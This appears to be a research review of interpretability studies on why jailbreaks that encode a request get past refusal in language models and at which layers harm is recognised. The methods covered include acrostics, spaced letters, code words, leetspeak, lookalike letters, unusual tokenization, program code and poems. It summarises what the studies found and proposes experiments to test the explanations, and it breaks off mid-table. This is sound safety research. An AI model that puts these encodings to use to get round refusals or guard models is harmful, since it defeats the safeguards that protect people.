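Haiku then began its answer by restating the request. On the restated word, both request-specific features reached about 80% of their plain-text level. This time Haiku could draw on its own plain-English phrase, which had the action and the object side by side.

Haiku still had only about a 5% chance of beginning a refusal there. Slightly further on, about 30% of completions switched to a refusal mid-sentence. Once Haiku had named a first specific item, it almost always continued to the next comma or full stop. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to pressure to be grammatical and consistent. The model has learned to write normal sentences, which rarely break off halfway through a list.

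At the start of the next sentence, the harmful-request features combined with features for a new sentence to promote "However", and Haiku stopped helping. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but held attention fixed, Haiku refused directly, without "However". When they let attention change as well, Haiku continued answering. So the sentence boundary helped Haiku refuse mainly through its effect on attention, which the graph does not show.

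The explanations for encoded jailbreaks apply at different points in this one reply.

| Point in the exchange | What the features showed | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | No sign of the whole word, and two harm-related features at about 2% | The word was not yet decoded |
| Word written | Object and request for instructions active separately, and possible harm features at about 30% and 10% | Recognition failure |
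| Request restated | Request-specific features at about 80%, with a 5% chance of starting to refuse | Unused recognition |
| New sentence | Harmful-request features promoted refusal | Nothing, but recognition had come late |

The reply as a whole is a case of late recognition. Recognition failure lasted for a few tokens, followed by a brief period of unused recognition. The label "unused recognition" is less certain because the 80% figure is for features specific to making the weapon, and the claim that Haiku now represented the request as harmful relies on how those features behave in plain text.

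### A spelled-out word that the model refused

A follow-up by the same team weakens this explanation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey report that Haiku was more likely to refuse when the letters of the word were spaced out, as in "B R E A D", instead of hidden in a phrase, than when the word was in plain text. They had expected it to be somewhat more willing to answer.

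They also tried a harmless request about how to detect the weapon instead of how to make it. The table shows Haiku's replies to the versions of both requests.

| How the word appears | How to make it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Refuses | Answers |
| Spaced letters | Refuses | Refuses |
| Acrostic | Begins to answer, then stops | Answers |

With spaced letters, Haiku put the word together before it began to reply. The features for the word then directly activated harmful-request features, and Haiku refused. Chen and Lindsey found no features specific to making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence. So Haiku seemed to represent the object without the request, as it had in the acrostic, where it kept answering. Chen and Lindsey acknowledge that this appears to contradict the earlier explanation.

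When Haiku refused the harmless version, it wrongly described the request as one about creating weapons. When Chen and Lindsey strongly suppressed the features for refusing, Haiku correctly described the request as one about detection. It seems to have started refusing and then filled in something it would normally refuse. The description of a request in a refusal is therefore poor evidence of what the model understood.

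Chen and Lindsey speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature that would confirm this. Much of the input to the early harmful-request features came from error nodes. The feature for the word can't fully explain the refusal, because it was more active on the plain-text question about detection, which Haiku answered.

Alternatively, it may matter who writes the word. The general harmful-request features respond mostly to harmful requests from a user. With spaced letters, the word forms in the user's turn, while in the acrostic it first appears in the model's reply. Perhaps a dangerous word can activate these features without a clear request only when it is in the user's message, though neither experiment tested this.

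The two cases at least show that two ways of hiding the same word can have opposite effects on the same model. Without the harmless request as a comparison, Haiku would have seemed to recognise harm in spaced letters as well as it did in plain text. Chen and Lindsey describe their findings as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### What the graphs leave out

The main weakness of the acrostic case is that the crucial step happened in attention, which an attribution graph takes as given. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved or why other information didn't. The proposed failure to join the object to the request is a case of information not moving. Lindsey and colleagues inferred this failure by comparing graphs and supported the inference with the intervention, but they did not observe it.

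The graphs also include only active features. When a request-specific feature is inactive, the graph doesn't show whether it received no input or another feature suppressed it. Both happen in Haiku. For example, when it answers a question about a famous athlete, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features that are active by default. Adding the missing feature to the acrostic shows that it would have been enough for a refusal, but not why it was missing.

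Newer methods could fill part of this gap. A model computes how strongly one token attends to another from the activations at both positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In a multiple-choice question, they found that certain parts of the attention mechanism respond to a feature marking the correct answer. Moving that feature to a wrong option changed Haiku's answer. They leave the question of how models bind properties to things for future work. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use a different method to find the parts of the attention computation that carry such bindings. Applied to the acrostic, either method might show whether the activations at the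 written word contained features for attending to the user's request that failed to match it, or contained no such features.

It is also unclear how far the case generalises. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Small changes to this prompt, such as swapping one word of the phrase for another with the same first letter, could make Haiku refuse as soon as it had restated the request.

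The acrostic hides only the object and leaves the rest of the request in plain English. Base64 encodes the whole request, so a model that decodes the object probably decodes the action too. That might make joining them easier, or harder if the model recovers only fragments. Such questions are currently hard to answer with this method. Ameisen and colleagues applied it to a request for malicious software written with jumbled letters and capitals, roughly like "bEka BrAed". Haiku refused the request, but they could not trace the cause because almost all the nodes on the jumbled text were error nodes.

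Haiku also answered the acrostic without any written reasoning. A model that reasons before replying, such as GPT-5, could spell out the word and restate the request in its reasoning, then recognise the harm before it starts to answer.

### Later circuit studies

Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing software, which other researchers can now use on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, groups including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind have helped replicate and extend the method. But later circuit studies of jailbreaks have mostly looked at techniques that leave the request in readable English.

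In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts in Llama-2-7B, using role-play, changes of subject and similar attacks. Only four attacks succeeded. Success was moderately correlated (0.46) with how much the strongest paths in the graph changed, but not with how many features became weaker. They conclude that successful jailbreaks reroute the computation rather than only suppressing safety features.

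Their comparison can't really test whether an attack suppresses safety features, because they paired each attack with a harmless prompt, such as a request to explain photosynthesis, which would activate few of those features anyway. A proper test has to compare the attack with the same harmful request in plain text, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

Two other studies focus on the point just before the reply. *ADAG* (2026) groups features automatically and applies this method to a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B. It traces influence from the last token before the answer and finds one group of features associated with refusal and another with compliance. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) studies nonsense suffixes. The model refused when the jailbreak circuit, 5% of its connections, was removed only while it chose its first token. This focus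 suits attacks that are decided at the first token. In the acrostic, the informative changes came later, so a graph of the first token would have missed the recognition even though it showed the spelling.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the timing of refusal, although its requests are in plain text. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal starts in the early to middle layers at the token that names the harmful thing, and builds up over the tokens that follow. An acrostic contains no such token. If refusal works the same way in Haiku, it could start only when the model wrote the word itself, and would then have to build up over tokens that were already part of the answer.

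## Does a model recognise harm when an ordinary word stands in for a harmful one?

A code word is spelled normally, but its meaning depends on the context. Researchers can therefore follow a single token through the model's layers and see when its meaning changes.

A capable model can learn a new meaning for an ordinary word from a few sentences that use it in place of another word. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. ChatGPT read sentences with "zebra" in place of "cake", and when the user asked how to make a zebra, it gave a recipe with flour, sugar and eggs. The recipe was for a striped cake made from alternating vanilla and chocolate batter, so the ordinary meaning of "zebra" seems to have survived alongside the new one.

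### How context changes a word

The initial vector for "carrot" is the same in every text, but attention then adds information from words such as "tuned" and "concert". It also adds information from earlier uses of "carrot", whose activations already contain some of the musical context. After enough layers, the activation at the last "carrot" may be close to the one "violin" would have had in the same place.

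Models combine the words of a familiar phrase into a single meaning within a few layers. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) traced how Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the activation at the last word, "Wales", represented only a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 it represented the title Princess of Wales, and by layer 6 it represented Diana herself.

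A model given a new meaning for a familiar word may still fall back on the old one. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested 870 harmless word pairs on Qwen2.5-14B. For example, they tested whether the model would complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." with "letter" instead of "mouse". An explicit instruction to swap the meaning raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. Without an instruction, a single example such as "The letter eats crumbs" barely changed the substitute word's probability. After an instruction, one sentence that contradicted it could reverse its effect. These probabilities measure which word the model would write next, so they are only indirect evidence of how it understands a word it reads.

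### Reading a word's meaning with Patchscopes

Patchscopes, the method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used on "Diana, Princess of Wales", takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into another so that the model puts the activation into words. To read "carrot" at layer 20, a researcher runs the model on the carrot sentences and saves that layer's output activation at the last "carrot". They then run the model on a second prompt, replacing a placeholder's activation with the saved one, and let the model continue the text.

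The second prompt determines what the method reveals. For "Diana", it was a list of names with short descriptions, so the model wrote a description. Yona and colleagues used a list in which every item appears twice, such as "cat" and "cat", with a question mark as the last item. The model tends to repeat whatever the question mark's activation represents, so it should write "carrot" if the saved activation still had the word's ordinary meaning and "violin" if it had taken on the new one.

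The model can't read the carrot sentences after the saved activation is inserted, so if it writes "violin", the clue must have come from the activation. But the model keeps processing the activation and may complete a meaning that was only partly there. A list of repeated words may also favour the ordinary word, because a model could represent both that the token is "carrot" and that it refers to a violin, and repeating an item mainly requires the token. A prompt that asks for a description might reveal the new meaning at an earlier layer.

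Yona and colleagues also found the readings numerically unstable. Readings from early layers mostly reflected the current token, while those from later layers increasingly reflected the next one. The most faithful reading was sometimes among the ten most likely words but not the top one. To compensate, they combined the probabilities from two positions and compared them with those from the same prompt without an inserted activation.

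### When the harmful meaning arrives

Yona and colleagues applied this method to 29 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers, had failed to refuse. In each request, an ordinary word replaced the harmful one. On average, the ordinary word's probability was high in the early layers and then fell, while the harmful word's probability started low and rose in the middle to late layers.

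This is good evidence that the model worked out what the code word meant before it began to answer. It is weaker evidence that the model recognised harm, because Patchscopes identifies a word and Yona and colleagues did not measure a harmfulness direction. In the acrostic case, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a dangerous object without connecting it to the request, and the same could have happened here.

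The average may also hide differences between requests. If 10 of the 29 requests took on the harmful meaning by layer 10 and the other 19 only at layer 20, the average at layer 12 would still favour the ordinary word.

Logit lens results from a larger model give some support, but only for one example. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the lens showed the harmful word at the substitute word's position by layer 55 of 80. It showed the harmful word at the token just before by layer 40, perhaps only because the context led the model to predict that word next. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens did not detect the change. Yona and colleagues published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but other researchers do not seem to have repeated the measurements.

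### An early check or a mixed meaning

The best vector for controlling refusal in Llama-3-8B comes from layer 12, where the ordinary meaning still dominated on average. Yona and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model might then fail to refuse.

One possible explanation is that the model looks for harm mostly in its early layers, before the ordinary word has taken on its harmful meaning. Yona and colleagues compare this to a software bug in which a program checks a file, someone swaps the file for another, and the program opens the new one without checking it.

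The other possibility is that the activation holds both meanings at once, with the harmful one strong enough to guide the answer but too weak to trigger refusal. The striped cake seems to be a harmless example of such a mixture.

If the model checks for harm in its early layers, it could represent the harm fully in later layers and still not refuse. This would be unused recognition rather than late recognition, because the delay is between layers, before the model has written anything. If the model instead represents a mix of the ordinary and harmful meanings, that would be closer to a partial failure of recognition.

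A simple model shows how the predictions differ. Let m be the share of the harmful meaning in the substitute word's activation at a given layer:

activation = (1 − m) × ordinary meaning + m × harmful meaning

Suppose a model with an early check refuses if m is above 0.4 at layer 12, and a model with a mixed meaning refuses if m is above 0.7 at layer 28. Both can give a harmful answer if m is above 0.4 at layer 28.

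| Case | m at layer 12 | m at layer 28 | Early check | Mixed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code word, no intervention | 0.1 | 0.6 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful meaning arrives earlier | 0.5 | 0.6 | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmful meaning is stronger in late layers | 0.1 | 0.9 | Answers | Refuses |
| Earlier and stronger | 0.5 | 0.9 | Refuses | Refuses |

The measurements on 29 requests resemble the case without an intervention, where both explanations predict that the model will answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the timing and the strength of the meaning separately.

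Researchers could also compare code-word requests that the model answers with ones it refuses. If the model answers because it checks for harm too early, the harmful meaning should appear sooner in the refused requests. If it answers because the code word's ordinary and harmful meanings are mixed, the harmful meaning should be stronger in the refused requests. If the timing and strength of the harmful meaning were the same in both groups, neither explanation would account for the refusals. Yona and colleagues selected only requests that the model had failed to refuse, so their data don't allow this comparison.

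### Does the model check for harm at layer 12?

The case for an early check assumes that the model detects harm at layer 12, but Arditi and colleagues did not choose the layer for that reason. They chose the candidate vector that reduced refusal most when removed from all layers and tokens, as long as adding it could cause refusal and removing it barely affected harmless replies. The best vector came from layer 12, but the test doesn't show that refusal depends on that layer in particular. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only suppress the words that begin a refusal.

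The vector also came from a different position, the marker that ends the user's turn, whereas Yona and colleagues measured the substitute word. At any layer, attention can use only what the model has computed for earlier tokens so far, so the marker at layer 12 could not get a meaning that the substitute word acquires at layer 20. But it could get the harmful meaning directly from the surrounding sentences. Measuring that meaning at the marker would show whether this happened.

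The best vector comes from layer 25 of 80 in Llama-3-70B, but from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. If the models checked for harm at these layers, code words should work much less well on Qwen 72B, because it would have more layers to work out the harmful meaning before the check. This would be fairly easy to test, although the two models also differ in their safety training.

Other research gives more general reasons not to assume that a model reads information where an intervention works best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, is a poor guide to which layer to edit to change the fact. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a monitor that read a harm representation in Qwen2.5-1.5B caught every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. At the best settings, adding the harm direction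 to the activations raised refusal of harmful requests to between 71% and 83%, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

Direct tests of timing give mixed support to the idea of an early check. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, refusal of plain-text requests started in the early to middle layers, which fits that idea fairly well. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested the effect of removing a harm direction at one layer, using 200 jailbreak prompts that a model would normally refuse. Removing it around layers 14 to 18 reduced refusal substantially, but removing it at layer 4 or 30 reduced refusal by only 5 to 8 percentage points. This suggests that harm information matters most in the middle layers, where the model might already have begun to reinterpret a code word. The small effect at layer 4 is hard to interpret because later layers could have rebuilt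 the signal.

Refusal can also change much later in the model's layers. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, compared prompts ending in a harmful word with the same prompts ending in a neutral one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the difference in internal activity at that word barely predicted refusal. A shift at the end of the prompt, common to different harmful words, predicted it better. The small networks in the late layers produced 73% of this shift, while attention reading the word directly produced 1%. In all eight models they tested, adding or subtracting the shift nearly nine-tenths of the way through the layers changed how often the model refused.

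This is evidence against an early check that makes the final decision by layer 12. But the harmful words were in plain text, so the late layers may have been using information that was available early. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also respond to a harmful meaning that emerges only in later layers.

### Refusal that depends on particular words

Refusal may also depend more on certain words than on what they mean in context. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

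They also scored 71,583 words by how far each one pushes Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal when it comes at the end of a prompt. The scores correlated at 0.78 with predictions from the vector the model assigns each word before processing any context. If refusal depends this much on the word itself, a code word might not trigger it even if the word takes on a harmful meaning early and completely. That would explain the 29 answered requests without assuming an early check or a mixed meaning.

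But the scores come from words with their usual meanings, so they don't show what happens when the context gives a word a new meaning. If refusal depended only on individual words, a model would never refuse a request because of what a code word stands for.

### Larger models and more context

Results from Google's Gemma 3 suggest that models can sometimes recognise harm behind a code word. Yona and colleagues tested four sizes of the model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and varied how many sentences established the code word's meaning. They sorted the replies by hand into harmful answers, literal answers and refusals.

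The smaller models often took the code word literally. If "carrot" stood for "violin", for example, a model making this mistake might explain how to hold the vegetable. Larger models needed less context to adopt the word's new meaning, and they refused more often when given more context.

Yona and colleagues see this as support for a mixed meaning, since extra context could strengthen the harmful meaning until it triggers refusal. That is plausible, but extra context might also make the harmful meaning appear earlier, in which case a model that checks for harm early would also refuse more often. They did not report how the Patchscopes curves changed with the amount of context, which would help to separate the two explanations.

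The additional sentences could also reveal the topic on their own. "Tuned", "strings" and "concert" suggest music even if the model doesn't work out what "carrot" means. Similarly, a model might refuse because the surrounding sentences are about something dangerous. To check, researchers could follow the same sentences with a harmless question and measure the harm gap.

The refusals are weak evidence of what the model recognised. Yona and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it identified the harmful request, but their example, from a Llama model, reads only "I can't answer that."

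A model can also recognise harm after it has begun to answer. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a request that used a code word, then ended by saying that it could not and would not give such instructions. This fits late recognition, though one reply isn't enough to tell how common that is.

### Moving the meaning to an earlier layer

Yona and colleagues did not test whether refusal returns when the harmful meaning arrives earlier. Back-patching, a method described in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), could test this. Researchers save an activation from a late layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. The study applied this to questions that require two facts in a row, where a model may find the first fact too late to look up the second. In Llama 3 8B, back-patching could correct 39% or 47% of the wrong answers, depending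 on which token's activation the researchers replaced.

Researchers could back-patch a code word by saving its activation at layer 24, where it has taken on the harmful meaning, and inserting it at layer 8. If the model checks for harm in its early layers, it should then refuse more often. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that back-patching helps with two-step questions by strengthening facts that the model recalled too weakly in its early layers. Back-patching a code word might likewise make the harmful meaning stronger as well as earlier. More refusals would therefore also be consistent with the word carrying a mix of its ordinary and harmful meanings.

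A second change could help separate these explanations. Researchers would leave the early layers alone and, from layer 16 onwards, replace the substitute word's activation with the harmful word's activation from the plain-text request. If the model refused again, the harmful meaning would not need to be present in the early layers. If it refused only after the insertion at layer 8, an early check for harm would be more likely. If neither change restored refusal, refusal might depend on the original word's effect in the first layers, or on information at other tokens.

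Both changes would also need testing on harmless questions about the same dangerous thing, such as how to detect it, because the model might be reacting only to the thing's name.

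## Do altered spelling, unusual tokenization and program code hide harm in the same way?

Leetspeak, lookalike letters and program code probably don't all hide harm in the same way. They all keep a request's meaning and change the form in which it reaches the model, whereas a code word keeps its ordinary spelling but refers to something else. Program code gives the strongest evidence from models' internals that they fail to recognise harm. For most of the others, nobody has made the measurement that would show whether recognition fails.

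### One word, many tokenizations

Before a model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, merges the pair that most often occurs together in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. To cut up new text, the tokenizer applies these merges in the order it learned them.

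Suppose the rules join b and r into "br", e and a into "ea", "ea" and d into "ead", and finally "br" and "ead" into "bread". The word then becomes a single token. The leetspeak version has no e or a, so only the first rule applies. Lookalike letters block the same rules, because a computer stores Cyrillic а and е as different characters from the Latin ones.

The tokens can also change while the text stays the same. Llama 3's tokenizer always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. The word has six gaps between its letters, and each can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide it, though a division is valid only if all its pieces are in the model's vocabulary.

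| Change | What a reader sees | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | bread | bread |
| Tokenization only | bread | bre + ad |
| Leetspeak | br34d | br + 34 + d |
| Lookalike letters | brеаd | br + е + а + d |

Someone who runs an open model can feed it any of these tokens directly. A chat service that accepts only text splits that text into tokens itself, so its users can't choose an unusual tokenization. The technique is still useful in research because it separates the effect of the tokens from the effect of the spelling.

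### Meaning and refusal under unusual tokenization

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) tested whether models still understand text split into unusual tokens. They measured how far a tokenization is from the standard one by counting the new tokens it needs. Changing "token" + "ization" to "token" + "iza" + "tion" takes two new tokens, so the distance is 2.

They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, sampled 128 tokenizations at each distance from the standard one, and measured how often a model gave the correct answer the highest probability. Accuracy fell gradually with distance in Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Fifteen questions are too few for precise figures, but small departures from the standard tokenization clearly left much of the meaning intact.

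Refusal seems to weaken over the same range. For one harmful request, Geh and colleagues sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance and 32 answers to each. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving high scores to relevant answers that were not refusals. Answers to the standard tokenization tended to score lowest. As the distance grew, OLMo 2's scores mostly rose, while Llama 3's rose and then fell.

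Compliance should rise and then fall if refusal weakens before understanding does. It is roughly the share of requests the model decodes times the share of those it doesn't refuse. To use invented figures, a model that decodes every request and refuses 95% of them complies with 5%. When requests are further from ordinary text, it might decode 80% and refuse half of those, so it complies with 40%. When they are further still, it might decode only 30% and refuse 40% of those, so it complies with 18%.

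Geh and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training. They argue that pre-training is large enough for the model to learn a text's meaning across many tokenizations, while safety training is too small for it to learn refusal across them. This is another case of mismatched generalization, and the explanation doesn't settle whether the model fails to represent the harm or represents it but doesn't refuse.

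Their tests of guard models, whose only task is to judge harm, weakly suggest that unusual tokenization can impair that judgement. Llama Guard missed 17 of 520 harmful requests with standard tokens and 84 with tokenizations chosen to make Llama 3 comply, though it still caught most of the requests. But a guard can also represent harm and still let the prompt through, as Zhang and colleagues found with ciphers, so the extra misses may not be failures to recognise harm.

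*Which Words a Model Fears* found that the vector a model assigns to a word before processing any context predicted fairly well how far that word pushed the model towards refusal. When a word is split into unusual pieces, the model never uses that vector. Later layers might still rebuild the word's meaning from the pieces, as they do with the words of a familiar phrase. The model would then understand the request without the cue that usually helps trigger refusal.

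That is speculative, because Geh and colleagues measured only behaviour. Measuring a harmfulness direction on the same text with standard and unusual tokens would be a particularly clean experiment, since the wording would be identical. Harmless requests split just as finely would control for the number of tokens.

### Leetspeak and lookalike letters

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how a model internally represents harmfulness when it processes leetspeak. Ball and colleagues came closest, but they left leetspeak out of their harmfulness comparison because it rarely worked as a jailbreak in their tests.

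The low success rates could mean that the models recognised the harm, since leetspeak often changes only some of the letters in a word and its tokens may still resemble those of the original. They could also mean that the models failed to read the text, since small models often struggle with leetspeak. Gemma 2 9B would be a reasonable choice for a proper test, because it handled leetspeak fairly well in Gross and colleagues' experiment.

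Lookalike letters may weaken a model's internal representation of harm without removing it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* computed a harmfulness direction from plain text and found that it worked less well on unseen requests written in these letters. However, the lowest score was no better than sorting the requests by length, and refusal rates partly reflect how the model reacts to being told that the text is encoded.

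### Requests written as program code

Presenting a request as code changes its format more than its spelling. A request for a bread recipe might become an unfinished function called bake_bread for the model to complete. The words are still readable, but the prompt looks like a programming task.

Chua and colleagues compared an attack of this kind with a role-play attack and one that rewords the request. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests to compute a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The table shows their results for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, measured at layer 27 of 32, where the two directions differ most.

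| Request | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain text | High | High | High |
| Role-play | High | Low | High |
| Rewording | Negative | Raised | High |
| Program code | Near zero | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless, plain text | Low | Low | Low |

The role-play attack fits unused recognition, because the model registers the harm but the refusal signal stays low. Code lowers both the harm signal and the refusal signal, so in these respects the prompt resembles a harmless one. The model still gives a harmful answer, so it must have understood the request. Recognition failure predicts this pattern, in which the model understands a request without registering that it is harmful.

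For program code, the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction stayed near zero at every layer, not only at layer 27. With code words, the harmful meaning appeared in the middle to late layers, so the model may check for harm too early. Such a delay is a poor explanation for program code, because the signal never rose.

Under role-play and rewording, the two signals recover strongly once the answer begins, but too late to stop it. The results for code are less clear. In Chua and colleagues' main plot, answers to the code attack fall between harmless and ordinary harmful ones, which suggests partial late recognition. But a later plot and the discussion of limitations group the code attack with harmless text during the answer too, which would mean the model hardly recognises the harm even while writing it. Chua and colleagues measured each kind of attack at the answer token where its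 signal peaked, so the main plot doesn't show how soon recognition came.

Results from Qwen2.5-7B were similar at the prompt. The code attack also worked better on larger models. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge rated the harmfulness of the answers at 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Chua and colleagues attribute this kind of increase to larger models understanding the prompts better.

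Chua and colleagues used ordinary chat messages as their harmless requests, with no harmless code, so a low score for harmful code could reflect the format rather than a failure to recognise harm. Suppose harmful requests score 0.4 in plain text and 0.05 in code, and harmless ones score 0 in plain text. If harmless code also scores 0.05, the model has failed to recognise the harm. If harmless code scores −0.35, the model still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before, and the code format has lowered both scores equally. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when computing the directions.

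### Harmful code compared with harmless code

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of three groups of code-completion prompts: 50 harmful ones that the model answered, 50 harmful ones that it refused, and 50 harmless ones. In the early layers, the three groups overlapped. From layer 16 of 32, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the harmful prompts it had answered lay close to the harmless ones.

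They conclude that the model can't distinguish the successful prompts from harmless code. Part of their evidence is plots made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It represents each activation as a point and tries to keep close neighbours together. Distances between clusters on the plot mean little, and the layout varies with the starting positions and with a setting for the number of neighbours. With only 50 points per group, a few odd prompts can change the plot.

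Two groups can also overlap on such a plot when a probe could easily separate them. Activations in this model have 4,096 coordinates. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt differ by 1 along the harmfulness direction and by 0.1 along each of the other 4,095:

distance = √(1² + 4,095 × 0.1²) ≈ 6.48

Two harmless prompts that differ by 0.1 along every coordinate are 6.40 apart, which is almost the same distance. A plot based on distances would mix the groups, even though their scores along the harmfulness direction would be far apart.

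Liang and colleagues also ran an analysis that doesn't depend on a plot. They subtracted the mean activation for harmless code from the mean for refused prompts, then scored refused prompts, successful prompts and harmless code along the resulting direction. If refused prompts and harmless code differed only by chance, successful prompts should have scored about halfway between them. Instead, they scored close to harmless code at every layer, so they share something with it.

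The prompts may have in common only that the model was about to answer them. Liang and colleagues took their activations from the last token, which in Zhao and colleagues' experiments mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. The direction Liang and colleagues used also combines harm with refusal. A model that recognised the harm but didn't refuse could therefore produce the same scores.

When the researchers steered successful prompts towards the refused ones, the model refused more of them, especially with changes near layer 16. Steering the refused prompts the other way made it answer. These effects don't show that the direction carries a judgement of harm, because any direction that controls refusal would produce them. The scores followed the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, though with only 27 refused prompts, and the gap was largest in the final layers, where activations increasingly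 reflect the words the model is about to write.

Chua and colleagues separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction but did not include harmless code. Liang and colleagues included harmless code but did not separate the two directions. Scoring harmful and harmless code along a direction that passes the reply inversion task would combine both controls.

The wording may also cause some of the effect attributed to the code format. When Liang and colleagues stripped the comments and other English descriptions from their prompts, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 20%. Before that, much of the request was evidently still in English, in milder terms than the original. Rewording alone made the harmfulness signal negative in Chua and colleagues' experiment, so a test of code should compare the same wording inside and outside a program.

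### Poems

Rewriting a request as a poem also changes its form while keeping its aim. A request for a bread recipe might begin "Teach me how flour and water rise / to meet the morning, warm and gold". Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tested 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 poetic versions on Qwen3-14B, with its written reasoning switched off. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the poems.

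They analysed attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, rather than activations. For the first 50 tokens of each answer, they averaged the attention paid to six kinds of prompt token, such as punctuation, figurative language and harmful content. They did this separately for three stages of the answer and four groups of layers, which gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 averages per prompt.

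A probe on these numbers distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the answer was unsafe were only about 67% accurate within prose and 66% within poetry, where guessing would be right about half the time. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model detects the poetic form but processes it largely independently of detecting harm.

The high score for style may come partly from length, since the poems were 3.3 times as long on average. Attention from each token adds up to 1, so if a model spreads it evenly, each token gets about 0.033 in a 30-token prompt but about 0.010 in a 99-token prompt. A probe could separate many poems from prose by this difference alone. Consistent with this, more attention per punctuation mark or function word predicted prose.

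The low score for safety is weak evidence about recognition. Every request was harmful, so the probe predicted the model's behaviour, not the harmfulness of the request. A model could represent harm clearly in all 2,397 prompts and still answer some of them for other reasons. The 72 numbers are also coarse, because 33 of the model's 40 layers were averaged into one group. To show that poems hide harm, a study would need harmless poems for comparison and a harmfulness direction in the activations.

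A smaller experiment, with 30 pairs of prompts, gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers added and removed poetic devices one at a time. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the researchers had replaced an alarming word with a milder one to make the rhyme. In a further test, moving the harmful terms from the prose into the poems changed the outcome, while swapping moderately neutral terms did not. Vocabulary therefore seems to matter more than rhyme.

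### Which failure fits each transformation

The table gives the explanation that best fits the internal evidence, with role-play included for comparison.

| Transformation | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Unused recognition | Leaves the request in plain text |
| Program code | Recognition failure, perhaps with partial late recognition | No study both separated harm from refusal and included harmless code |
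| Lookalike letters | Weakened recognition | The probe may partly detect length |
| Poetry | Undecided | No measurement of harmfulness |
| Unusual tokenization | Undecided | Behaviour only |
| Leetspeak | Undecided | No internal measurement |

These differences could still have a common source. Leetspeak, lookalike letters and unusual tokenization all remove the usual token for an alarming word, while poems and reworded code tend to replace the word itself. If that token normally triggers a model's response to harm, the transformations would differ mainly in how well later layers make up for its loss. Researchers could test this by restoring the usual token and leaving everything else transformed. The missing token would explain both leetspeak and code if the harmfulness signal returned in each. If the signal returned only in leetspeak, the format of code would be hiding harm in some other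 way.

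## Which changes to a model restore refusal, and what do they reveal about the cause?

Several changes can restore refusal, including putting the request back into plain wording, and each tests an explanation of why refusal failed. Strengthening the connection between recognising harm and refusing should make a model refuse an encoded request if it already recognises the harm but doesn't use that information. If it doesn't recognise the harm, the same change should do little, because there is no signal to pass on.

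| Change | Recognition failure predicts | Unused recognition predicts |
|---|---|---|
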